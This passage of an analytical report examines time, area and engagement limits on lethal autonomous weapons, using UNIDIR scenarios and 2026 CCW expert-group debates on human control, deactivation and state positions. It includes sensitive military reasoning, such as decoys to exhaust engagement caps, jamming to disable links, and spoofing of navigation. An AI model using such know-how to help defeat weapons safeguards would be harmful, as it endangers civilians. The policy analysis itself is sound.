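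An area limit restricts where a weapon may strike, but it does not make everything inside the area a lawful target. In a naval case from the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a navy considers autonomous weapons that would attack vessels entering a "denial zone" in a strait that merchant ships still use. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether presence in the zone would be enough to make a ship a military objective. On the ordinary definition it would not, because crossing a line the attacker has drawn contributes nothing to the enemy's military action.

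### What may change after activation

A short strike window gives civilians less time to enter the search area, for example by driving to market or returning to a village when the shelling stops. A small search area contains fewer roads they might use. The time of day also matters, since a road that is empty at three in the morning may be full at eight. On 1 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the United States said the text should mention adjusting an attack as well as limiting it, because changing the time or place is sometimes the better measure.

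Time limits give little protection to a tank crew that decides to surrender, because even a ten-minute limit may be too long. They help more when a whole unit surrenders by agreement. The opposing commanders then need to know when the last active munition will stop searching for the unit's vehicles, and where the unit can assemble outside every search area.

Crews do not need to send further orders to a munition that stops searching before a ceasefire begins. If governments agree on a ceasefire at short notice, however, crews must be able to recall or deactivate any munitions still in flight. A small search area does little to protect a general ceasefire, since one strike anywhere may restart the fighting.

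A moving front line is mainly a problem for area limits, because the boundary stays where the crew drew it. If the crew's own army advances into the search area, the munition may attack captured tanks that friendly soldiers are driving. If the enemy withdraws, the munition may search a town where only civilians remain. A short strike window gives the front less time to move.

### Why time and area have to be set together

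The exposure formula in the legal argument multiplies area by time, but the two are also linked in another way. A target that moves after someone last saw it could be anywhere within a circle that grows with every minute:

Search area needed = π × (speed × time since last sighting)²

If the information is twice as old, the crew has to search four times the area. Roads and rivers usually make the real area smaller than the circle. The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

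| | City | Open country | Open sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's speed | 15 km/h | 40 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Time since last sighting | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Search area needed | 44 km² | 314 km² | 11,310 km² |
| People per km² | 10,000 | 50 | 0.02 |
| People in the search area | About 440,000 | About 16,000 | About 230 |

The search area at sea is more than 250 times as large as the one in the city, but the city area has nearly 2,000 times as many people. Most of them would never be near a strike, but the crew would still have to consider far more ways a strike could go wrong, and the facts behind its approval would change faster.

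A single maximum area for every operation would therefore be too loose for cities or too strict for the sea. This supports China's argument that different battlefields call for different measures, but it is not a reason to remove duration and area from the text, because a commander can set both limits differently for each operation.

The scenarios in the compendium show why commanders may find this hard. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which presented the project to delegates as a field manual in March 2026. According to UNODA, UNIDIR also ran four workshops on the scenarios during the expert group's final session. Most of the cases discussed here come from an imaginary war between two states, Alpha and Beta. Each describes a mission and ways an autonomous weapon might carry it out. Users can vary conditions such as civilian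 presence or jamming, and discuss legal questions that the compendium leaves unanswered.

In one scenario, Alpha wants to destroy a mobile air-defence missile launcher in a crowded city. The launcher transmits only briefly, moves through narrow streets and imitates civilian radio signals. In the favourable version, several sensors place it within a radius of one block, and a commander might approve a search of that area for a few minutes. In the adverse version, tall buildings and smoke obscure the launcher. The commander knows less about where it is and would need looser limits, either a larger area or a longer strike window to catch the next transmission. Either change would expose more civilians.

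In another scenario, a supply convoy mixed with civilian traffic is approaching a canal bridge, and Alpha does not know which vehicle carries the most valuable cargo. If Alpha waits for better information, the convoy may cross the bridge and disperse into a more populated area. A commander could let the munition strike only on the approach to the bridge and only until a set time. The area limit would protect people on the other side if the convoy arrived early, and the time limit would stop the munition from waiting for later traffic if the convoy never came.

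### A geographic limit and a limit on the situation of use

The ICRC wants states to allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This limit on the situation of use depends on what is inside an area rather than where its boundary runs, so a desert of a thousand square kilometres might meet the condition when a single street does not.

The two limits also differ in who can apply them. A munition with satellite navigation can compare its position with a boundary, but it usually cannot establish that nobody is sleeping in a farmhouse. People have to check that before activation and then make sure it stays true, for example by watching the roads or putting up barriers. If a family drives into the area, the situation that made the weapon's use acceptable ends, even though the boundary has not moved.

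The ICRC's condition is very strict if read literally. Farm buildings, bridges and power lines are normally civilian objects, so few places on land would meet it. Even the strait in the naval scenario might not, because it has communication cables and pipelines on its bed. The ICRC's reasoning on proportionality suggests a narrower reading, because it refers to keeping civilians and civilian objects out of the area that the strikes affect. But nobody knows in advance where in the search area a strike will occur, so the commander would still have to consider nearly all of it.

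Existing IHL does not require civilians to be absent, so the ICRC's proposal would prohibit some attacks that are now lawful. An army defending a city could lose the use of most autonomous weapons there. The argument for the restriction is that a commander who does not know where a strike will happen cannot properly weigh the harm it may do.

A less demanding rule could keep these weapons out of concentrations of civilians. It would still allow a munition to search farmland with scattered houses. The CCW protocols already restrict booby traps in populated areas and incendiary weapons within a concentration of civilians. The defined perimeter in the December 2025 draft was less strict than either option, because the area inside it did not have to be free of civilians.

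### Several military objectives in one town

Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I limits how a commander may draw an operating area in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. It bans bombarding clearly separate military objectives there as if they were one. The classic case is area bombing, in which aircraft hit a whole district because it contains a few barracks and factories.

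A commander who approves strikes on "any military vehicle in this town" also draws one boundary around separate targets. The commander could argue that each munition would strike a single vehicle and not the streets between vehicles. On that view, the article restricts the effects area and has little to do with the search area.

The law on mines weakens this defence. The ICRC points out that the amended mines protocol of 1996 extends the ban on area bombardment to mines. A mine also explodes only when a particular object triggers it, so a weapon is not exempt from the rule just because each explosion has its own trigger. The comparison is imperfect because many mines react to anything heavy enough, whereas a munition with a good target profile would ignore most civilian traffic.

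The article matters most for states that, unlike the ICRC, treat a whole operation as one attack. If such a state adds together the military advantage of destroying ten vehicles across a town, it comes close to treating them as one objective. It could argue that one attack may have several objectives, but it would have to show that the commander had considered each one.

A safer approval would give every known objective its own small search area. This is hardest when the objectives are close together. In a third UNIDIR scenario, a command post, two infantry platoons and an anti-armour team occupy three adjacent apartment buildings, with civilians possibly on the lower floors. The treaty does not say how far apart objectives must be to count as clearly separate. Alpha could argue that the three buildings form one defensive position, but that argument is weaker if Alpha's weapons can hit the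 command post without bringing down the other two buildings.

The rule leaves more freedom in the countryside. In another scenario, Beta's forces are spread along 30 to 40 kilometres of mountainous border, where supply traffic passes through several villages. Article 51(5)(a) would not prevent Alpha from drawing one search area over the forests and fields, but Alpha would have reason to exclude the villages.

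### A ship's gun, a loitering munition and a swarm

A ship's close-in defence gun may stay on for weeks but fire for only a few seconds. Limiting how long it stays on would do little to protect civilians and might leave the crew defenceless. The gun's radar constantly updates its information about approaching objects, so outdated information is a smaller problem than for a munition far from its crew. But the search area moves with the ship, and a circle of a few kilometres may be empty in mid-ocean but contain ferries and helicopters near a port. The most useful limit therefore restricts the situations in which the gun is used, for example by requiring the crew to switch off automatic firing before the ship enters busy waters.

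Air defence is also an exception to the idea that a smaller area is safer. In an airbase scenario, Alpha detects a formation of fast drones approaching the base. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask where the defenders should engage the drones, given the risk from debris and failed interceptions. If the land is sparsely populated far from the base but not near it, a larger search area could protect civilians by letting the defenders shoot earlier.

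A munition that loiters for hours has the opposite problem from the ship's gun, because its crew's information becomes outdated while it waits. A commander could divide a nine-hour Harpy flight into nine one-hour strike windows, each opening only after a person has checked current information and renewed the approval. If the radio link fails, the next window should stay closed. The army may then waste an expensive munition, and an enemy who can jam the link could easily cause this.

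Limits on each weapon in a swarm can fail to limit the operation as a whole. Suppose each munition may fly for an hour over five square kilometres. Twenty of them could cover a hundred square kilometres, or take turns over the same five and keep that area dangerous for twenty hours. The commander therefore has to limit the whole operation as well as each munition. The swarm must also be unable to exceed those limits by rearranging itself, for example by sending one munition to search the sector of another that has crashed.

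### When a weapon loses its link or its position

A munition that loses its radio link can still stay within its time and area limits if its clock and navigation work, but its crew can no longer intervene if a ceasefire begins or a school bus appears. According to a United Nations transcript, China told the expert group that some small autonomous weapons already deactivate when disconnected. Deactivation protects civilians well, but it is a poor solution for a weapon meant to work under jamming.

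Losing satellite navigation is worse for the area limit, because the weapon may leave its area without detecting it. Most such weapons can estimate their position from their own movement for a while, but the error grows. If it grew by one kilometre an hour, it would reach three kilometres after three hours without a satellite fix. A munition with a 20-by-20-kilometre search area would then have to keep three kilometres from every edge to guarantee that it stayed inside. That would leave a 14-by-14-kilometre square, about half the original area. Designers could make the permitted area shrink as the error grows and forbid any strike once the error became too large.

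Such a margin does not help against spoofing, because a munition that receives false signals may calculate a precise but wrong position. To detect the error, it would have to compare the signals with another source, such as its own motion sensors or the terrain below.

The time limit is more robust, since a clock on board needs no outside signal. It also limits how far a lost weapon can stray. A munition that flies at 150 kilometres an hour and has half an hour left cannot get more than 75 kilometres from its last known position, though it could still be anywhere within that very large area. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that planners derive technical requirements from the intended use, including how precisely a weapon must keep to its boundary and how well its communications must resist disruption.

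### Stopping the weapon

A limit on time or area works only if something stops the weapon when it reaches that limit. Designers can build in automatic self-destruction, which blows the weapon up, self-neutralization, which makes it unable to explode, or self-deactivation, which makes it stop working when a part such as the battery runs out. All of these carry some risk. A munition that destroys itself over a town may injure people below, and one that shuts down without exploding may fall with its explosive still inside.

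The alternative to an automatic mechanism is a person who supervises the weapon and can switch it off. Under paragraph 7D of the December 2025 draft, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" an automatic mechanism, so either would be enough. The ICRC prefers human supervision. If users cannot monitor a weapon and switch it off, the ICRC would require it to have a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup.

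The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because IHL does not set abstract time limits for weapons. It proposed that states neutralize or deactivate a weapon, to the extent feasible, when it no longer serves the military purpose for which they activated it. This wording draws on the mines protocol, and the ICRC uses a similar test for its backup mechanism but does not qualify it by feasibility. The test's weakness is that a munition may still serve its military purpose after civilians have entered its search area.

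The United States acknowledged the concern of Ireland and others that a long time may pass between a human judgement and a strike. It suggested separate measures, again where feasible, to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement". Norway argued for a firmer rule, under which a person whom the law requires to make a judgement must be able to apply the result to the weapon. For a munition that loiters for hours, this rule would in practice require either a working link or a strike window short enough for the original judgement to remain valid.

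Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. If a munition cannot break off the last ten seconds of its dive, it must begin its final dive at least ten seconds before the cut-off time. A supervisor who notices a child during those ten seconds cannot stop the attack. Someone assigned to supervise may also be unable to do so in practice, because one person cannot usefully watch fifty video feeds at once.

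The limits also mean little if the weapon can change them. The chair's August 2026 text would have allowed substantial changes to mission parameters only if a human made or authorized them. Belgium wanted that person to be an operator of the system, so that an employee of the manufacturer could not approve a change. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, arguing that a system may lawfully update itself within constraints people set beforehand. If a commander has set a cut-off time and an outer boundary, a munition could adjust its search within them without weakening either limit. But Israel's wording would not require the commander to set them, and without them a munition could extend its own strike window as long as the resulting attack was lawful.

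## Limits on the number of engagements, and the absence of agreed figures

Limits on time and area work only as well as the estimates behind them, such as how many civilian lorries will pass and how often the seeker will mistake one for a missile launcher. A cap on engagements, which sets how many strikes are allowed before a person must decide again, still limits the number of strikes if those estimates are badly wrong.

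For example, the large operation in the legal argument's invented district has munitions searching 100 square kilometres for six hours, and the commander expects 12 wrong matches. Suppose 40 munitions are in the air, each with one warhead.

| What happens | Expected wrong matches | Wrong strikes without a cap | Wrong strikes with a cap of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and seeker perform as expected | 12 | About 12 | No more than 4 |
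| An evacuation raises traffic from 2 to 50 lookalikes per km² per hour | 300 | Up to 40 | No more than 4 |
| Fog makes the seeker misread every lookalike | 1,200 | Up to 40 | No more than 4 |

The cap works even if the commander did not foresee the evacuation or the fog. It would also hold if false satellite signals led the munitions out of their search area. After the fourth strike, someone has to approve any further strikes, and by then that person may know that the munitions are hitting lorries.

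A cap on engagements does not make the first strike more accurate, and one strike on a crowded bus could kill more people than four strikes on empty lorries. Correct strikes also count towards the cap, so a cap of four could stop the munitions from attacking a fifth launcher that is about to fire. Munitions with a single warhead can each strike only once, so the number launched is already a maximum. A separate cap matters when a commander launches more munitions than there are targets, such as forty to be sure of destroying four launchers, or when one weapon can strike repeatedly, like a gun or a drone that carries several bombs.

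### What counts as one engagement

In its position paper, the ICRC explains "engage" as applying force to a target. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS refers to "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously" but does not define an engagement. At least three things could be counted as engagements, and they give different totals.

| Event | Munitions or rounds fired | Objects hit | Selections by the weapon |
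|---|---|---|---|
| Four linked munitions agree on one tank and dive at it | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Four unlinked munitions each pick the same tank | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One munition hits a truck and destroys two others beside it | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A ship's gun fires 200 rounds at one missile | 200 | 1 | 1 |

Counting munitions best indicates how much explosive an operation may use, but it makes little sense for a gun. Nobody can count the objects hit until afterwards. Counting selections best serves the purpose of the cap, because each selection is a choice of target that no person made. It also fits the ICRC's view that a weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and strikes a target.

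This method still needs a rule for counting groups. The chair's example of a specific group of targets, according to a United Nations transcript, was a single formation. A state might therefore count an attack on a formation of ten tanks as one engagement, unless the rule required each tank to be counted separately.

A cap must also specify whether it applies to each weapon or to the whole operation. A cap of one strike per munition lets a swarm of twenty strike twenty times. Under a cap of five strikes for the whole swarm, the munitions have to keep a common count, and if the enemy jams their links, they cannot tell whether the five strikes have been used up. The crew could solve this before launch by letting only five munitions strike, once each, and using the rest to search. A strike would then be lost whenever one of the five crashed before attacking.

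A cap on engagements is harder to apply to a gun defending a ship against a salvo. If thirty missiles approach and the gun may engage only ten, the eleventh may sink the ship before anyone can renew the approval. An enemy who learned the cap could send ten cheap decoys first. The crew could set the cap as high as the gun's ammunition allows, but then the cap would restrict nothing. The safety of nearby civilians depends much more on what the gun may shoot at and where the crew switches it on.

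### The dispute over deleting the words

In den Bosch explained on 1 September 2026 why his August suggestions left out the number of engagements. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he wanted to streamline the text, and delegations did not agree that the words were needed alongside a limit on the scale of the operation. Germany and South Korea supported the deletion, saying that "scale" already covers the number.

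Other supporters objected to the cap itself. Czechia said that the number of engagements alone does not meaningfully indicate whether a use complies with IHL. A system facing several incoming threats may need many engagements in a very short time, so Czechia wanted states to judge compliance by the circumstances and anticipated effects instead of "a predetermined numerical threshold". Spain agreed and recalled that it had opposed a numerical limit in earlier sessions. Türkiye said that nobody could practicably fix a number in advance for coordinated operations by several platforms. Italy thought that a cap would be ineffective and could lead to "the proliferation of systems". Russia also welcomed the deletion, as did Denmark that afternoon.

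Czechia is right that the number of strikes alone is a poor guide to whether they are lawful. A system may lawfully strike thirty incoming missiles but break the law with a single strike on a bus. Limits on duration and area have the same weakness, yet Czechia itself listed geographical and temporal limits among the ways in which people can exercise judgement before deployment. The deleted words also set no threshold, so each state or commander would have chosen the number and could have set a high one for air defence.

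Italy did not explain how a cap would cause proliferation, but armies would probably field more weapons to get around it. If each weapon may strike only five times, an army that wants fifty strikes can field ten weapons. This is a good argument against a cap for each weapon. A cap on the number of strikes one human decision may authorize would avoid the problem, because adding weapons would not add strikes. The December wording did not specify which kind of cap would apply.

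Türkiye's objection is strongest for a swarm that adapts to what it finds. But a commander who cannot say how many strikes an operation may involve will also have trouble judging its effects in advance, and the ICRC regards making that judgment as a legal duty.

The argument that the words were redundant fits poorly with the argument that they were unworkable. If "scale" already includes the number of engagements, restoring the words would have added no new limit, and a limit that is unworkable when stated separately is still unworkable as part of "scale". Germany used both arguments in one sentence, saying that the limit might not apply in all cases but that restricting the scale would cover it. The deletion was harmless only if states continue to read "scale" as including the number of engagements, and Spain's longstanding opposition suggests that some may not.

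Delegations that wanted the words back gave several reasons:

- Portugal considered the number relevant to whether a state had complied with IHL and to how grave a violation was.
- Egypt called the limit one of the few "quantifiable and verifiable safeguards" in the text, and said that without it states could more easily satisfy the measures in form without substance.
- Ireland saw it as one of the few concrete constraints on how long a human judgement could stand in for later ones.
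- Norway told the afternoon meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that limiting engagements "before some kind of reauthorization is required" is a practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended.

Mexico regretted the loss too, but was open to other wording that would allow states flexibility. Stop Killer Robots argued that a system that can carry out an unlimited number of engagements seems neither lawful nor acceptable.

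Egypt's point about verification applies mainly within an army, where investigators can see the records. They can compare the number of strikes with the number approved more easily than they can reconstruct what an officer foresaw. Other states will rarely see those records. Ireland's argument works for a weapon that finds targets quickly, since it soon reaches the cap and further strikes require a new decision. A munition that finds no targets for eight hours uses none of its cap, so only a time limit would end its authority to strike. Norway made the best case for the cap because it described what should happen when the weapon reaches it.

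Whether the adopted text restored the words remains unclear.

### Limits without figures

The December 2025 draft sets no maximum area, number of hours or number of strikes, and the later drafts added none to the measures. On 1 September the ICRC told the expert group that the measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds", and no delegation proposed one in that day's debate. The two paragraphs the ICRC wanted to add contain no figures either.

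There are good reasons for the absence of agreed figures. As the comparison of city and sea showed, an area that is dangerously large in one place may be unusably small in another. If a treaty allowed six hours, an officer might also take that as permission to operate a weapon for five and a half hours over a busy town, when the circumstances justified only ten minutes. Published figures would help an enemy, who could wait out a known time limit or use decoys to exhaust a known cap on engagements. Agreement would also have been difficult because the group works by consensus, and some states did not want even the unquantified limits to be compulsory.

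Without agreed figures, a state can comply by setting very wide limits. It could approve strikes on military vehicles over 10,000 square kilometres for thirty days, with up to 500 engagements, and correctly say that it had restricted target types, area, duration and number. Critics would then have to show that the people responsible could not adequately anticipate and control the effects, which the December draft also required them to do. That again requires a judgement about foresight, which the limits were supposed to make easier to check.

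The ICRC saw the missing thresholds as a reason to keep the measures compulsory. Even if a compulsory limit specifies no figure, someone has to choose one, which may never happen if the limit is optional.

### Three treaties that contain figures

Ukraine told the same meeting that one of the measures had parallels going back to the Hague Conventions of 1907, though the transcript omits the letter of the subparagraph it meant. Article 1 of the eighth convention, on submarine mines, forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. The hour starts when control ends, which may be later than release. The convention sets no such figure for anchored mines, but they must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings. Under article 3, states must also do their utmost to make anchored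 mines harmless "within a limited time".

The amended mines protocol of 1996 sets stricter figures for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. Under its technical annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

The protocol is much looser for anti-vehicle mines delivered in the same way. Article 6(3) requires a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with a backup designed to stop the mine from working once it no longer serves its military purpose. It sets no number of days. The United States took its wording on deactivation from this provision rather than from those that specify figures.

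The third treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, includes a count. It bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition from the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
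- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

This is the closest precedent for an engagement cap. A submunition that detects and strikes an object by itself fits the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon, which includes sensor-fused munitions. The convention allows up to nine such strikes from one shell or bomb. But it does not limit how many shells an army may fire, and a hundred shells could carry 900 submunitions. Any cap that applies to each weapon separately has this weakness. The convention also exempts munitions designed exclusively for air defence, which is one way to meet Czechia's concern about incoming threats.

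### Whether figures could work here

The figures in all three treaties apply mainly to how a manufacturer builds a weapon. An engineer can test whether a mine becomes harmless within an hour or count the submunitions in a shell, and the result does not depend on where the weapon is used. A commander, by contrast, chooses the area and duration of an operation for a particular place. Each figure also covers a narrow kind of weapon, while the expert group's definition may cover anything from a ship's gun to a swarm.

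CCW parties can agree on figures by consensus, as they did in the 1996 protocol. They made the protocol easier to accept by letting states postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. The cluster munitions convention sets a firm number partly because states negotiated it outside the CCW, so the United States, Russia and China could not veto it. Those three countries have not joined the convention.

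A universal maximum area therefore looks unrealistic, but numerical limits on design are more plausible. States could limit how long a loitering munition may keep searching after it loses contact with its crew, much as the 1907 convention set a one-hour limit for drifting mines. They could also require a minimum reliability for self-destruction, as they did in 1996. The obvious place for the time limit was the measure on timely deactivation, but an enemy could then shut down every munition in the area by jamming its link to its crew. Drifting mines posed less of a dilemma, because after an hour a mine might be as dangerous to the navy that laid it as to the enemy.

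The 1996 protocol also sets one numerical limit on how soldiers use a weapon. Article 5(6) waives the usual fencing and marking for up to 72 hours for certain mines that throw fragments in one direction. The mines must be in the immediate proximity of the unit that placed them, and soldiers must monitor the area to keep civilians out. States could set a similar limit for one kind of autonomous weapon in one kind of situation, such as a gun that guards a fenced base.

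For other operations, a treaty could leave the figures to commanders but require them to record the maximum area, strike window and number of strikes before activating the weapon. The figures could stay secret during the fighting, and investigators could later compare them with what the weapon did. A commander could still choose very wide limits but might have to defend them. The December draft did not require such a record.

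## How states differ on the limits

Germany supported deleting the limit on the number of engagements, but it also wanted to keep human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. A state's view of one limit therefore does not reliably show how firmly it wants to regulate autonomous weapons. Five broader disagreements matter more: whether the limits are duties or examples, whether they restate IHL or add to it, whether people must be able to intervene after activating a weapon, who sets the limits, and whether the text containing them should be binding.

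States set out most of their positions on 1 September 2026, when the expert group debated the paragraphs on human control and the measures for exercising it, including the limits. The table also draws on later statements. A dash means that a state's position on that question was unclear.

| State | Duties or examples | Relation to IHL | After activation | Who sets the limits | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
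| Ireland | Duties | Explain how IHL applies to new technology | People keep the capacity to act | — | Binding protocol |
| Austria | Firmer wording | — | One prior authorization is not enough | Common rules preferred to national approaches | Binding protocol |
| Bangladesh | Duties | — | Remote or procedural involvement is not enough | — | Binding instrument |
| Egypt | Duties | Means of complying with IHL | Human judgement and control throughout the life cycle | States, named in the text | — |
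| Pakistan | Duties, or at least not options | — | People keep the capacity to act | People, never the weapon | Binding instrument |
| United States | Limiting harm is always necessary, but the method varies | Means of complying with IHL | Intervention where feasible | Each state, under its own obligations | Voluntary norms |
| United Kingdom | — | Means of complying with IHL | Controls across the life cycle | — | — |
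| Canada | Depends on context | Means of complying with IHL | Control before or during an attack | Each state, according to circumstances | — |
| India | Options | Means of complying with IHL | Deactivation is not always possible | — | — |
| Israel | Examples | Existing IHL is sufficient | Prior measures can be enough | — | Opposed a binding commitment |
| Türkiye | Examples | No new legal standard | No constant direct control | — | Non-binding |
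| Russia | Examples | Existing IHL is sufficient | Direct or indirect control | Each state | Opposed new restrictions |
| China | Methods vary with the battlefield | — | No constant control | No uniform standard | — |

### Duties or examples

At least eleven states treated the measures as examples or said not all of them would always be necessary: Australia, Canada, Czechia, Finland, France, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States. At least seven wanted the measures to be mandatory or objected to wording that made them look optional: Bangladesh, Belgium, Egypt, Ireland, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. These counts come from the United Nations transcript of the morning and the United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon, and cover only states that spoke.

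Egypt objected partly to the grammar of the chair's August text, which did not say who had to take the measures and had no verb of obligation, so states could treat the list as aspirational. Egypt wanted the paragraph to name states as the subject, followed by "shall" or "should ensure". Ireland argued that states cannot use such weapons lawfully without the measures, and that if the group reduced them to examples, the text would do little more than repeat IHL.

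India told the same meeting that a state might implement one or two of the measures but not all of them. It preferred the formula of the 2023 report, under which states should take the measures "where necessary". It also suggested replacing "restricting" with "adjusting", which could also mean enlarging a search area.

European states had often worked together on the two-tier approach, and France, Germany and Norway had sponsored joint papers on it, but European states disagreed on whether the second tier's restrictive measures should be mandatory. France said that commanders choose the measures case by case and do not always need all of them, and Czechia rejected a "mandatory and cumulative checklist". Belgium wanted the list to be mandatory but not exhaustive, so that states would have to take the measures on it and further measures would still be possible. Other delegations tended not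 to distinguish between whether a list is mandatory and whether it is exhaustive.

The United States generally preferred a list of options, but it considered some measures always necessary. In the morning it asked the group to decide whether the measures were options or always necessary, and said it would rather have a longer list from which states could choose. By the afternoon it had named three measures that it considered always necessary under the rules on attacks: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and taking measures to limit civilian harm. Feasibility would affect how thorough these measures are, but not whether a state has to take them.

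The US delegation also objected that "can" was too weak in the paragraph on limits. It argued that the rules on attacks require people to limit a weapon's effects, not just to be able to do so. Its own version listed measures that "define or restrict the scale, duration, and geographic scope" of an operation, along with adjustments to target types, timing and location. Under this version, people would always have to limit the harm but could choose how. The crew of the radar-hunting munition could, for example, set a small search area but no time limit, which the ICRC's reading of the list would not allow.

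### A restatement of IHL or an addition to it

In 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea jointly proposed draft articles that based prohibitions and other measures on existing IHL. Their approach has changed little. All but Poland spoke in the debate of 1 September 2026, and none of the six treated human control as a separate legal obligation. Australia was the most explicit, calling control and human judgment a means of complying with IHL.

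Türkiye gave the fullest legal argument for this view, according to the United Nations transcript. A rule of customary law exists only if states follow a practice consistently and believe that the law requires it. Türkiye said that state practice on autonomous weapons is still forming, so no customary rule of human control exists yet, although it fully agreed that such control is valuable as a policy. The United States endorsed the point.

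The ICRC argues that control over a weapon's effects follows from existing rules, so showing that no freestanding rule exists does not refute its position. Denmark took a similar view. It accepted that IHL has no explicit rule on human judgment and control, but said that using an autonomous weapon lawfully always requires some form of human involvement.

The United States and the ICRC therefore both derive the limits from the rules on attacks, but they disagree about whether anyone could comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions without setting every limit. The United States thinks a state needs only the limits that those rules require in the circumstances, while the ICRC thinks a user needs all of them, though the details vary. The ship's gun is the best example for the United States, because limiting how long it stays on does little to protect civilians. The ICRC could reply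 that the crew may set a very long duration, but such a loose limit would add almost nothing to what the law already requires.

Other states wanted the text to go beyond IHL, or at least fill in its details. Ireland argued that the CCW exists because general principles need elaborating when new weapons appear. According to the afternoon United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka said that existing legal frameworks were not designed for algorithmic warfare and need specific, binding operational rules. JURIST reported that by November, a majority of governments at the Review Conference held that existing laws of war were not made for automated targeting decisions.

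Egypt thought it could bring the two sides together with a sentence it proposed in March, which stated that compliance with IHL requires human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. Control would be compulsory, but only as a means of obeying existing law. The sentence would probably not have satisfied the United States, which told the United Nations meeting that it could not support a standard of control "emanating from IHL" if that standard required a set of measures.

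#### Which law the limits serve

States also disagreed about which parts of international law the text should mention. The chair's August version said autonomous weapons must comply with applicable international law, "in particular IHL". Türkiye, Israel and Russia wanted to mention only IHL. Portugal, Chile, Brazil and Ukraine defended the broader wording, because human rights law and the law of state responsibility can also apply in war.

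Limits may have to be tighter if they serve human rights law as well as the rules on attacks. Under the rules on attacks, a commander need only take all feasible precautions and ensure that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Human rights law may require more, for instance when soldiers police an occupied town.

The United States suggested "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase based on the CCW's preamble. South Korea and India supported it, and Switzerland, Peru and Australia were open to it. Norway preferred the chair's wording but thought the American phrase meant much the same, because it would include human rights law wherever that law applies in armed conflict. On 3 September the chair aligned the paragraph with the preamble, according to that day's transcript (United Nations, 2026). The following week he told the Review Conference's preparatory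 committee that control and human judgment support compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. The American phrase seems to have prevailed, but if Norway is right, it excludes less law than Türkiye or Israel wanted.

### Acting on a weapon after activation

Ireland proposed that people should be free to control a weapon directly or indirectly, as long as they kept "the capacity to give effect" to their legal judgement throughout its operation. According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland argued that the longer a weapon operates by itself, the less meaningful a decision made before activation becomes. Ireland denied that its proposal would require constant direct control and said that existing state practice met the standard.

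Mexico, Brazil, Panama and Colombia supported the proposal, and Denmark found it promising. Germany liked most of it but wanted to delete "throughout the operation of the system" because the phrase might imply constant oversight, and Finland agreed. Singapore went further, saying that a duty to give effect to judgments throughout the operation seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and was impracticable in air defence.

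Israel wanted the text to state the result the law requires and leave out the decision-making process. Its version allowed either form of control as long as the weapon's use complied with IHL. It argued that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design and settings, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

An advantage of an outcome test is that it does not prescribe a method that new technology may make obsolete. But at launch a commander can only estimate the likely effects, and Israel wanted to delete the chair's clause that required people to make a determination based on those effects.

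Russia objected to the same clause because forecasts can prove wrong, and asked who would decide afterwards whether a commander had forecast the effects correctly. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine pointed out that afternoon that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had judged commanders by what a reasonable military commander would have anticipated. Under that standard, a court can find a forecast reasonable even if it proved wrong.

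#### Care and capacity

Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. Suppose a crew studies recent photographs of a valley, sets a sensible boundary and a one-hour cut-off, and then loses the radio link as refugees start to arrive. The crew has taken care but lacks the capacity to act on what it now knows. Pakistan feared that under the chair's wording a determination made in good faith would be enough, whatever the crew could do afterwards.

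The United States came closer to Ireland's position than Israel did. It accepted that people must put their judgments into effect through control, including measures taken before a weapon is used. Pakistan welcomed this, but the two states differed on whether diligent preparation is enough. The United States said that measures to intervene in a weapon's operation are sometimes not feasible, so it would not require them for every use.

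Norway took a middle position. It said that a determination before activation can be enough but is not always enough, because the duty of constant care requires a new assessment when circumstances change. It therefore added to Ireland's sentence that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgments "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". A nine-hour search of farmland would almost certainly require a new assessment, while a short attack on a radar in an empty desert might not.

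Switzerland and Austria both said that a prior decision was not enough, but they asked for different things. Switzerland objected to relying on a legal assessment alone and wanted the necessary technical and operational measures to be in force. A geographic boundary and a timer set before launch could meet that demand if they actually constrained the munition. Austria said it could not accept any wording that made a one-off authorization sufficient, and wanted the text to mention changing circumstances and reassessment. The same boundary and timer would not satisfy Austria if the area then filled with people and nobody could respond.

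The United Kingdom thought that focusing on a single moment would miss important controls. In its view, people give effect to legal judgments through measures applied to the weapon, to how they use it and to the environment they use it in. Czechia gave the most detailed list of what people can decide before deployment: the weapon's purpose, its permitted target profile, limits on area and time, and the conditions for starting and stopping it. It was also the only supporter of indirect control to spell out that nobody may hand the legal assessment to another autonomous system.

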